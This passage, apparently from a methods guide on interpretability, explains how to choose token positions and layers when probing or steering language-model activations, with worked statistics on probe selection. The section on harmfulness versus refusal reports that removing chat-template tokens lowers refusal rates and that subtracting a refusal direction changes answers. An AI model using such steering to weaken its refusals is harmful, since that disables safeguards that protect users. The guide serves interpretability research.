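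The user position may also have been at a disadvantage. All eight messages end with "What do you think?", and the user reading seems to come from the period before that question. If so, the reading could not reflect the request for the model's opinion. Distance might matter as well, since the colon is right next to the reply. Readings at every token from the period to the colon would show whether the change happens when the turn ends or builds up gradually before that.

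The same study shows gathering more directly, though in a single example. The researchers compared two versions of a message from someone who has been married for ten years. In one version things have been really "good" lately, and in the other really "hard". Both then continue with the same words about an anniversary party. In the late layers, a small difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the shared words, and it was very pronounced at the colon. The colon and the words about the party are identical in both versions, so attention must have brought the difference to the colon.

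If the colon reflects the coming reply, it is a poor place to measure the user's emotion. A caring reply to an angry user can produce a high reading for "loving" and a low one for "angry", so a researcher who treated these readings as the user's emotion would misjudge it.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A similar mix-up can occur in research on refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

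They suspected a difference because the models refused less without the template tokens that follow the instruction. On a standard set of harmful instructions, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3% and Llama 2's from 100% to 85.3%. The instruction was complete in both cases, so processing at the template tokens seems to contribute to refusal.

Finding out what each position represents takes some care, because models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones. A direction that separates these two groups could stand for harmfulness or for refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed the mean activation of each group at each layer and position and then used the exceptions as test cases. Some harmful instructions get accepted, and some harmless ones get refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" For each exception with activation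 h, they calculated

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity and each μ is a group mean. A positive s means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful instructions. The exceptions should have opposite signs depending on what the position represents:

| Exception | If the position represents harmfulness | If the position represents refusal |
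|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | s > 0 | s < 0 |
| Harmless but refused | s < 0 | s > 0 |

At the last token of the instruction, the averages followed the harmfulness column in all three models. At the last template token, they followed the refusal column. This began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The team also tried the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token before the last one. Averaged over layers 9 to 20, only the last instruction token had the harmfulness pattern for both kinds of exception in all the models.

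The choice of exceptions weakens this comparison somewhat. For the instruction position, Zhao and colleagues could use harmful requests that a model accepts when the template tokens are missing, many of which it refuses in normal use. For the template position, they needed requests that the model accepts even with the full template, so they had to add a dataset with categories that models often accept. The accepted harmful requests at the two positions were therefore probably different, and the more blatant ones would look harmful at almost any position. In a separate analysis of Llama 2, many but not all of the harmful instructions it accepted in normal use still counted as harmful at the last instruction token, which partly addresses this problem.

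### The reply-inversion test

Clustering shows only what can be decoded at a position, so Zhao and colleagues followed it with a steering experiment. They used differences in means to compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions.

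To test whether a direction makes the model treat an instruction as harmful or merely promotes refusing, the researchers added a question after each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that "No" would mean the instruction was harmless rather than signal a refusal. For a harmless instruction, adding the direction should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the instruction as harmful, but leave the answer at "No" if it merely promotes refusing.

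On harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction shifted answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The team also tried the harmless-to-harmful direction from neighbouring positions, and the direction from the last instruction token had the strongest effect in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.

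Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template, because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. That weak effect fits the idea that refusal takes shape late in the prompt, but the two conditions now differ in which tokens were changed as well as in the direction added. The team calls its work an existence proof and allows that harmfulness and refusal may be interleaved in other ways.

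Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations at the last prompt token, using harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it accepted, and calls it a harmfulness probe. It would score well on held-out requests of the same kind. A separate harmfulness probe would be useful for the exceptions, where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, but in those cases this probe would mostly indicate whether the model is about to refuse.

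### Two positions in one study of temporal preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues seem to give contradictory advice about token position. Moving away from the end of the prompt improved their probe in one experiment, but in another the model's preference became clear only near the end.

Moving from the last prompt token, a template line break after the word "assistant", to the last word of the answer raised accuracy from about 93% to 99.2% (see the section on probes). The move also increased the length of the steering vector from 2.62 to 30.30, and the team concluded that the old vector had been "essentially normalized noise".

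The activation at the line break contained a good deal of information about the answer. A probe classified about 112 of 120 test activations correctly (93%), while guessing would get 60, give or take 5 or 6. Picking the best of 36 layers could not produce a gap that large by luck. Attention must have brought the information there from earlier tokens, because the line break is the same in every prompt.

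Activations at a fixed token have much in common, so the class means can lie close together, which would explain the short vector. But accuracy depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread within each class. For illustration, if the probe's scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the class means are Δ apart, then accuracy with the threshold at the midpoint depends only on Δ/σ. An accuracy of 93% needs a ratio of about 3.0, and 99.2% needs about 4.8. On these assumptions, the separation improved by a factor of 1.6, while the vector's length grew by a factor of 11.6. Most of the extra length therefore reflects the larger scale of differences at content words rather than a better signal.

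Length does matter if a study multiplies an unscaled vector by a fixed coefficient, since the short vector would then change the residual stream less than a tenth as much. Scaling both vectors to the same length and comparing their effects would show whether the line-break vector is useless for steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare only the vectors' length and accuracy.

In a different set of prompts, which described an investment decision, the preference became clear near the end of the prompt. A typical prompt asked the model to choose between 20,000 dollars in 6 months and 500,000 dollars in 10 years, and many also stated a time horizon. The team plotted the activations at layer 31 for four successive template tokens, from the end-of-turn marker to the word "assistant". The activations that preceded short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but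 were clearly separated at "assistant".

These results are consistent because the labels describe different things. In the probing experiment, the label described an answer that somebody else had written, and the text was complete at the answer's last word. By the line break, the model was preparing a reply, and a trace of the answer remained. In the investment prompts, the label was the model's own choice, which no word in the prompt states. The user's turn ended with the same formatting instructions in every prompt, so a rule such as "always read the last content word" would have selected text unrelated to the choice.

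The investment prompts also included an instruction to begin the reply with "I choose:", whichever option the model picks. The separation at the "assistant" token is therefore unlikely to reflect only a difference in the next token.

It is less certain that the preference was missing at the end-of-turn marker, because the plots come from principal component analysis, which also failed to separate the two kinds of answer in the probing texts. Training a probe at each of the four template tokens would show whether the choice forms at the turn boundary or only becomes more prominent there.

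### When to read somewhere else

The end of the prompt may be too late a position to check whether a statement inside the prompt is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the common practice of reading truthfulness from a statement's last token, such as the period in "Boston is in the US." A probe there relies on the model having carried the information forward, so the paper recommends reading at "US", where the statement becomes true or false. It also shows last-token probes classifying words such as "the" and "of" as true or false with high confidence, before the text has claimed anything. The paper acknowledges that in ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which token completes a claim.

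An alternative to choosing one token position is to read every content token and keep the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared this with reading the last token of the text, for truthfulness and for sentiment, and the highest score did worse in every case. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the last token, because the direction came from last-token activations. Earlier tokens have their own class means, so a direction fitted to them could have done better.

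The last prompt token is the wrong place to read when judging a reply that already exists. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used four models as observers to detect hallucinations, meaning unsupported claims, in replies. The last prompt token gave an AUROC of 0.522 to 0.524, barely above chance. The second-to-last reply token gave 0.632 to 0.703, and the average over all reply tokens gave 0.733 to 0.803. Averaging beat any single position in all 28 combinations of layer and observer tested. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined wrong answers to financial questions in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and the average over answer tokens beat the last prompt token in all three.

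Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is a different task, because the prediction has to come before the answer. *ReLope* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text, so that hard questions can be sent to a stronger model. It compared positions and layers and found that the last token was the best single position to read. However, it proposes using a learned weighting over all the text and image tokens instead. It argues that the model forms its last-token activation to produce an answer, not to make correctness easy to predict.

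### Indexing errors

Choosing a good position doesn't help if the code reads a different one. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that a fixed index often landed on a padding token or the end-of-sequence token. They fixed this by setting the index separately for each model so that it fell on the closing parenthesis of the answer choice.

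Padding tokens are fillers that give all prompts in a batch the same length. Suppose a batch contains prompts of 12 and 20 tokens. If the software pads on the right, the index −1 gives the last token of the longer prompt, but for the shorter one it gives a filler eight positions past its last token. If the software pads on the left, −1 gives the last token of both prompts.

This error is easy to miss because the probe may still work. In a typical implementation, a filler on the right can attend to the real tokens before it, so its activation contains some information about the prompt. If one class has longer prompts, the probe can also use differences in the number of fillers, which depends on prompt length. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that the code read the right token.

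The chat template also affects which token comes last in the prompt. Template code usually has an option to add the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If it is off, the last prompt token belongs to the end of the user's turn, and a researcher who means to read refusal may read something closer to harmfulness. Templates also differ between related models. Zhao and colleagues list a Qwen2 template that ends with the word "assistant", while Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a Qwen3 template with a line break after that word. Some experiments add the first characters of the reply to the prompt, which moves the last prompt token again.

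Locating a position relative to a known marker is safer than counting from the end. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the last end-of-turn marker and took the token before it. Printing the token at the chosen index for twenty prompts of different lengths takes a minute and catches most indexing mistakes.

### Matching the position to the question

A workable rule is to read the residual stream at the point where the label becomes true, or as soon after it as possible, because the model uses later positions for other computations. A request is harmful once the user has finished writing it. The refusal label describes what the model is about to do, so it applies just before the response begins. A claim can be labeled unsupported only after the model has written it.

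| What the label describes | Where to read first | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A statement or answer inside the prompt | The token that completes it | Reading the template, where only a trace may remain |
| The user's request or state of mind | The end of the user's text | Reading the last prompt token, which may reflect the coming reply |
| What the model is about to do | The last prompt token | Reading the user's last word, before the turn has ended |
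| A passage that could be anywhere in a long prompt | All prompt tokens, pooled | Assuming that the model has gathered it at the end |
| A reply that the model has written | The reply tokens, averaged | Reading the prompt, which comes before the thing to be judged |

The table gives only starting points, since none of these studies covers more than a few models. Saving activations at several positions takes little more compute than saving them at one, because a single run computes them all. A researcher can compare the user's last word, each template token and the average over the prompt on validation data, and use the test data only for the best option. If that option is not the one expected from the label, the probe may be detecting something other than what the label describes.

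## Choosing the layer: why the middle or later layers

Activations at the same token can contain quite different information at different layers. Early layers mostly represent the word itself, later ones combine it with its context, and the last few prepare the prediction of the next token. Researchers who want to read a concept that depends on context therefore usually start in the middle of the model or somewhat later. For steering, they also have to leave enough later layers to process the added vector, or it won't have a rich effect.

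### What changes with depth

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activation of their emotion vectors across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is a normal 1,000 mg in one prompt and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference in the activation of the "terrified" vector, so an early-layer reading would have missed the overdose. The difference grew in later layers, as the model combined the number with the words around it, and was largest at the colon after "Assistant".

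Negation shows the same change. In early layers, the emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word whether the text said "feeling" or "not feeling". By the late layers, its activation at that word had dropped to near zero in the negated version and stayed high in the other. A few tokens later, at the end of the user's statement, the activation differed between the two versions even in early layers. The earliest usable layer therefore depends partly on the token.

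The team also wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred to one of them, the activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones. The word "her" expresses no emotion, so the model had to retrieve the emotion from earlier in the text.

Early layers are the right place to look for some things, and might suit a study of wording. In the example about a couple whose marriage was going well or badly, the early layers differed most between the two versions at the words "good" and "hard", and barely differed at the identical words that followed.

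Although the emotion vectors respond to different things at different depths, the pattern of similarities between them is fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found this by comparing every pair of vectors at each of 14 layers. A vector from one layer may still not work at another, because rotating all the vectors together would change their directions without changing the similarities between them.

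Probe accuracy often rises with depth and then levels off. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained probes at many layers of four diffusion language models. These models start from corrupted text, such as a row of masked tokens, and refine all positions in parallel over many steps. In Dream, which has 28 layers, probes that distinguished positive from negative film reviews were 88.5% accurate at the first layer, 97.6% at layer 13, 98.2% at layer 17 and 98.0% at the last. The high accuracy at the first layer is unsurprising, since words like "awful" reveal a lot without any context. Probes for the topic of a news article reached their peak accuracy at later layers than sentiment probes in the models for which the paper gives both peaks.

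The best layer on such a curve may not be meaningfully better than the others. With 2,000 texts, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so Dream's advantage of 0.2 points at layer 17 over the last layer could easily be chance. It is more accurate to say that sentiment is easy to read from layer 13 onwards.

Near the end of the model, the stream shifts towards representing specific next tokens. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that processes text, audio and images. Over 90 runs, they tracked how the word for a target emotion, such as "joy", ranked among the model's possible next tokens. Its typical rank was in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. Probes could already decode the emotion at much earlier layers, so the jump shows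 when the model converts the emotion into a word rather than when the information first appears.

Zhou and colleagues saw similarly sudden changes in their two large models, at layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. In their two small models, MDLM and SEDD, the predictions formed gradually across the layers.

### What a vector can do at the last layer

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the stream x after the last block. The only step left is the output matrix W_U. Ignoring normalisation, the logits change from W_U x to

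W_U (x + αv) = W_U x + α W_U v

The added term, α W_U v, is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and it is the same for every prompt. For two tokens a and b with rows w_a and w_b in the output matrix, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a fixed factor:

p′(a) / p′(b) = e^(α (w_a − w_b) · v) · p(a) / p(b)

If the factor is 3, the ratio of token a's probability to token b's triples, whatever the model is writing.

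Normalisation changes this slightly. Let r be the number by which the model divides x, let r′ be the corresponding number for x + αv, and let W be the output matrix with the normalisation's fixed scales included. If z stands for the original logits, the new ones are

z′ = (r / r′) z + (α / r′) W v

The prompt now affects the size of the shift, and the original logits all shrink or grow by the same factor, but the vector still favours the same tokens. If the added vector is 0.12 times as long as x and at right angles to it, r′ is less than 1% larger than r.

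Since no attention comes after the last layer, the vector can affect later text only by changing which token the model picks now.

Adding a vector for "joy" in the middle of the model lets later layers turn it into something suitable, such as a cheerful verb where the sentence needs a verb. At the last layer, the vector can only make the same joyful tokens more likely at every position.

### How much a last-layer vector can still achieve

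A fixed preference for certain tokens can sometimes have a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added at one layer, to make the model better at maths. They repeated this for the other layers and compared the results with training the whole model.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last of the 28 layers closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. The team used the output matrix to find which tokens the vector promoted, and the top one was "To". The largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first word of the answer. When the team left the vector out and put "To" at the start of the original model's answer instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's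 gain.

The vector was the same at every token, but it mainly affected the first one because multiplying a token's odds by a fixed factor matters most where that token is already plausible. A factor of 10 raises a probability of 20% to about 71%, but a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.01%. "To" is a natural way to start a solution ("To find the area, ...") but is usually unlikely in the middle of one.

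In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap and mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word. When the model always picked its most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later tokens, where it was no longer useful.

A last-layer vector can therefore be effective when the model mainly needs a good opening word. This case is unusual, and it has little to do with changing a concept the model uses while computing its answer.

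### The second-to-last layer

Some researchers read or steer at the second-to-last layer by default. This avoids the layer most specialised for predicting the next token, and it leaves one block to process whatever they add. Taking the entry at index −2 also avoids an inconsistency in some software, where the last entry in the list of saved activations has already gone through the final normalisation but the earlier entries have not.

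In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, a vector at the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than one at the last layer. To find out how the final block used it, they took the trained vector and added it at different points:

- Before the block, it had its full effect.
- Between the block's attention and its MLP, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.
- After the block, it did about as well as a vector trained for the last layer.

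Most of the benefit therefore came from the MLP and the output matrix. In Qwen, even the part that went through attention did not depend on where the heads attended. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so adding the same vector s at every position changes the weighted average by a constant:

Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · (x(j) + s) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j) + W_V · s

This leaves out normalisation and assumes that the attention weights A stay the same. The experiments fit that assumption, because adding the vector only where a head calculates these weights made little difference. A vector trained for the point between attention and MLP also did as well as the original.

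Leaving one block after an intervention can thus make it more sensitive to context. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer's vector also made "calculations" more likely where the model would have written "solution", possibly because this word choice kept the model from ending its answer too early.

These results favor the second-to-last layer over the last one, but they don't make it a good default. Vectors at many other layers gave similar gains. The vectors were also trained to raise accuracy, so training could find a direction that worked with only one block left. A difference in means is calculated without regard to the output, and it depends more on later layers processing the added vector as the intended concept.

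### Layers that studies have used

Researchers have chosen their layers in several ways, some by experiment and others by following earlier work.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which they call causal tracing. They asked the model to label statements as true or false. At each layer and token position, they replaced the activations from a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France") with those from a true one ("The city of Paris is in France"). They used the results to decide where to compute a truthfulness direction.

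The table lists their choice alongside several others. Layer numbers follow each study's own counting, so some depths may be off by one layer.

| Study | Model | Layers | Depth | Purpose | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One layer | About 0.67 | Most emotion readings | Evidence that the emotion there shapes the coming tokens |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several middle layers | Middle | Reading and steering preferences | Comparison of effects across layers |
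| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Seven models with 28 to 80 layers | One per model | 0.66–0.68 | Steering | Earlier work |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Truthfulness direction | Activation patching |
| Du and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | Truthfulness direction | Activation patching |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 0.72 | Best probe | Comparison of all layers |
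| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 19–22 of 36 | 0.53–0.61 | Steering | Comparison of layers and strengths |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal | 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32 | 0.38–0.75 | Steering | Same depths as in another model |
| Zhou and colleagues | MDLM | 5–7 of 12 | 0.42–0.58 | Steering | Comparison of four groups of layers |
| Zhou and colleagues | SEDD | 5–7 of 12 | 0.42–0.58 | Steering | Same layers as in MDLM |

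Not all of the choices of a depth of about two thirds are based on independent measurements. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used a depth of 66–68% in all seven models because earlier work suggested that this depth has the most influence on meaning, so the seven models reflect a single choice based on that work.

They tested other depths in two of the models, but only for how well a fine-tuned model detects steering. In Llama 3 8B, detection was 35% at a depth of 50%, 88% at 67% and 77% at 83%. In Gemma 2 9B, it was at least 95% at all three depths, but the model gave false positives at a depth of 25%. Two thirds was thus a good choice for detection in Llama, and one of several good choices in Gemma. These tests don't show at which depth a vector most changes the model's other answers.

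An inherited choice of layers can make steering much weaker, as it did in SEDD. Zhou and colleagues steered both MDLM and SEDD at layers 5–7 so that they could compare the two models fairly, but steering SEDD worked far better at layers 8–10. Switching from strong steering in one direction to strong steering in the other changed the share of positive texts by 90.8 percentage points at layers 8–10 and by 38.8 at layers 5–7. Someone who only wants to steer SEDD would do better to use layers 8–10.

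The test used to choose a layer may differ slightly from the intervention itself. Du and colleagues' patching replaced whole activations, whereas their later intervention added one direction. A layer where replacing the whole activation changes the answer is a sensible candidate for steering, but a particular direction may still work better at another layer.

### How to run a layer sweep

A sweep tests the same method at many layers. For a probe, the procedure is:

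1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping related inputs together.
2. Fit a separate probe on the training set at each layer, and at each token position under consideration.
3. Choose the layer and position using the validation set.
4. Measure the accuracy of that one probe on the test set, and report it along with the validation results for all the others.

The validation results for all layers show whether the chosen layer stands out or belongs to a wide plateau of similar scores. On a plateau, a layer near the middle is a safer choice than the highest-scoring one, because a small change in the data is less likely to leave it outside the plateau.

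A steering sweep also needs a separate vector for each layer. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer and tracked the resulting change through the model. The change still had much the same direction after one layer, but a few layers later it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. Using a vector from layer 10 at layer 20 therefore tests something quite different from using layer 20's own vector.

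The strengths should be comparable across layers too, so they need to be scaled to the typical activation length at each layer. The fairest way to compare layers is to test several strengths at each one and compare the effects at the same level of fluency. The random-vector control is also needed at every layer, because a disturbance that has no effect at one layer may change the output at another.

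Steering sweeps take more compute than probe sweeps because every steering condition requires new runs, while a probe sweep can use activations from a single run per text. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts to test 28 layers with three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds. Testing every third or fourth layer first, then the layers around the best one, would require fewer runs.

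### Why the best of many probes looks too good

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of nine token positions in every layer of a 36-layer model, which makes 36 × 9 = 324 probes. Suppose also that the activations contain no information about the label, the two classes are equally common, and the test set has 100 items. Each probe will get about 50 items right.

Some probes will beat chance by luck. For a probe with a 50% chance of getting each of 100 items right, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 items, and the probability of getting 64 or more right is about 0.3%, or one in 300. With 324 probes, we should expect about one such result. If the probes were independent, the best of them would score about 64% on average. Reported alone, that score would look like convincing evidence, because a single probe chosen in advance would rarely do so well by luck.

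Real probes are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their stream. A probe that scores well by chance at layer 20 will probably do so at layer 21 too. If the 324 probes amounted to only 20 independent ones, the best would score about 59% by chance. A larger test set also lowers the best chance score. With 1,000 items and 324 independent probes, it would be about 55%.

The simplest remedy is a separate test set. A probe may score 64% on the validation set, but it will score about 50% on test items that weren't used to choose it. If there is too little data for three sets, a researcher can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training portion and tests the selected probe on the portion left out.

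Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire sweep, including the choice of the best probe. Doing this 100 times shows how high the best score can get by luck, and it accounts for the similarity between layers. Shuffling the labels for only the best probe would underestimate the role of luck, because it ignores the 323 other probes that could have scored highest.

The same problem affects steering. When Du and colleagues looked for a refusal direction, they followed earlier work and calculated a candidate at every layer and token position, then kept the most effective one. This is a good way to find a strong direction, but the effect measured on the prompts used to choose it will tend to be too large, so a fair estimate needs new prompts.

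When a concept is easy to read, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy inflates that accuracy very little, but which layer is best can still be uncertain. The temporal-preference probe made one mistake on 120 test activations at layer 26, an accuracy of 99.2%. A layer with two mistakes would have scored 98.3%, and that difference would be only weak evidence that layer 26 is better.

### Do the layers that read best also steer best?

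The layer where a probe detects a concept best may not be the best layer for changing it. A probe benefits from everything the model has computed up to that layer, but steering takes effect through the computation that follows. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy avoids a steering sweep, but it ignores this difference.

In Qwen3-4B, the two layers differed. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 26 of 36, but steering towards long-term answers worked best at layers 19 to 22. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the long-term answer over the short-term one, on a logarithmic scale. The score was 0.17 without steering. With a coefficient of 50, it was:

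| Layer | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

The score at layer 22 corresponds to the 3.4-fold increase in the odds of a long-term answer described earlier. At layer 25, steering still doubled the odds, so the decline is clear but gradual. The coefficient was the same at every layer, so if activations had larger norms at layer 25, part of the decline would come from a smaller relative change.

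Wang and colleagues report a far larger gap, "roughly twenty-six-fold". They steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy and used a separate classifier to estimate how joyful its replies were. Each injected vector was 0.12 times as long as the activation. The table shows the average change in the classifier's probability of joy over 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
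|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only (best for the probe) | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, so it compares the accumulated effect of steering at four layers with the effect of steering at one. The ratio is also very unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.10, which is within the interval, the ratio would be about 5.

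Wang and colleagues argue that a layer's position matters more than the number of layers, because layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27. But the interval for layer 18 includes zero, and going from layer 18 to all four layers added more (0.40) than moving from layer 27 to layer 18 (0.13). Their larger sweep, which used five random seeds, is better evidence that position matters. The effect on joy was greatest at layer 18 (+0.194) and close to zero in the first six layers and the last three.

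Layer 27 is also the final block, since the team counted layers from 0. A vector added there can only shift the logits of the current token, which already explains why steering there is weak. A fairer test of the general claim would use a model whose best probe is at a late layer with several blocks after it.

The probe result is the average accuracy of probes trained on audio or images and tested on text, so it measures how well an emotion direction carries over between kinds of input. Accuracy was around 56% on 125 texts, where guessing would give 20%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the exact peak is uncertain.

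Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had set two criteria, either of which would count as a separation between reading and steering. One was a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. The other was a distance of at least five layers between the two peaks. All three of their models met the second criterion and missed the first:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
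|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The correlations are all positive, so steering tended to work somewhat better at layers where probes were more accurate. Probe accuracy is a rough guide to where to steer, even though it doesn't peak at the layer where steering works best.

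In MiniCPM, the order is reversed, with the best probe nine layers before the best steering layer. Steering a little earlier than you read is therefore not a safe rule. But the steering peak in MiniCPM may be mostly noise, because the effects are very small. When the team steered the model at four layers, including layer 18, joy rose by only 0.022, and the interval included zero.

Wang and colleagues found that the best steering layer fell between 48% and 74% of the depth in all three models, and they describe this as an invariant of the architecture. Three models are few for such a claim, since best layers chosen at random would all fall within some band that wide about 17% of the time. The result supports starting a search in that range, but a new model's best layer could easily fall outside it.

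### Why the two can differ, and when they don't

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs two things: the concept must already be readable, and enough layers must remain. They express this as

steering effect at layer ℓ ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at ℓ − θ) × max(0, L − ℓ − τ)

where L is the last layer, θ is a minimum accuracy and τ is a minimum number of remaining layers. The first factor is zero in layers where the concept isn't readable enough, and the second is zero at the last layer. In between, the product has a peak.

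The team fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The formula then gave the right steering layer in Qwen and was off by one in Phi-4, but it predicted layer 10 instead of 19 in MiniCPM. It is easy to match a single peak by adjusting two numbers, so the two good fits are weak evidence. The miss in MiniCPM suggests that something else matters too, unless its measured peak is wrong.

The diffusion models MDLM and SEDD provide a cleaner comparison. They have the same architecture, with 12 layers, and the same training data. They differ in their loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Zhou and colleagues steered both with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. They adjusted the features that best separated positive reviews from negative ones, in three neighbouring layers at a time. In MDLM, they compared four such groups:

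| Layers | Sentiment probe accuracy | Change in share of positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 points | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 points | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 points | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 points | 40–43 |

The earliest group of layers had the lowest probe accuracy and the strongest steering effect. But probe accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between groups, and the last group still had about 80% of the first group's steering effect. This is a weaker dissociation than the "stark" one Zhou and colleagues describe.

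The perplexity column complicates the comparison. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and high values often indicate damaged text. It rose to 51 when the researchers steered the earliest group of layers, but only to 43 when they steered the last group. They could therefore probably have steered the later layers more strongly without damaging the text too much, which might have closed some of the gap.

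SEDD had no such gap, since its probe accuracy was highest in the later layers and steering was also much stronger at layers 8–10 than at 5–7. Zhou and colleagues explain the MDLM result by the number of blocks left to amplify the change, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has the same number of blocks. They attribute the difference between the models to the loss function. This is plausible because the models are otherwise so similar, but the evidence comes from only one pair of small models.

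Steering their larger model, LLaDA, also worked best at a late layer. Steering at layer 26 of 32 alone changed the share of positive texts by 67 points, the largest effect of the layers they used. Probe accuracy there was 98.0%, almost the same as the maximum of 98.1% at layer 23. The strongest individual features, however, were at layer 14, so the best layer for reading can depend on whether a study measures single features or the accuracy of a whole probe.

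A researcher who wants to steer should choose the layer by comparing the results of steering at different layers. If a full sweep takes too much compute, relative depths of about 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are reasonable first candidates, plus a later one in case the model behaves like SEDD. The probe can stay at its own best layer. In Qwen3-4B, for example, one could steer at layer 21 with a vector computed there and use the probe at layer 26 to check whether the change is still present five layers later.

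## Checking that a probe measures what its label says

A good score on held-out data shows that something in the activations correlates with the label, but not what it is. If every harmful request in a dataset is long and every harmless one is short, a probe that measures only length can classify them perfectly as harmful or harmless. The table lists the main ways a probe can score well without measuring what its label says.

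| What the probe may be doing | Typical symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the answer itself from other information in the activation | A flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails | Control task with random labels |
| Reading a correlate, such as topic, length, format or wording | A classifier that sees only the text does about as well | Text-only baseline, matched pairs, crossed design |
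| Detecting the instruction that produced the label | The score is the same whether or not the model followed the instruction | Sorting the examples by what the model did |
| Reading a quirk of its dataset | The score drops on data from elsewhere | New sources, and natural text without labels |

### When the probe solves the task itself

An activation can contain the information needed to work out a label that the model never computed. If it contains both numbers of an addition problem, a flexible probe can learn to add them and output the sum, even if the model never computed it.

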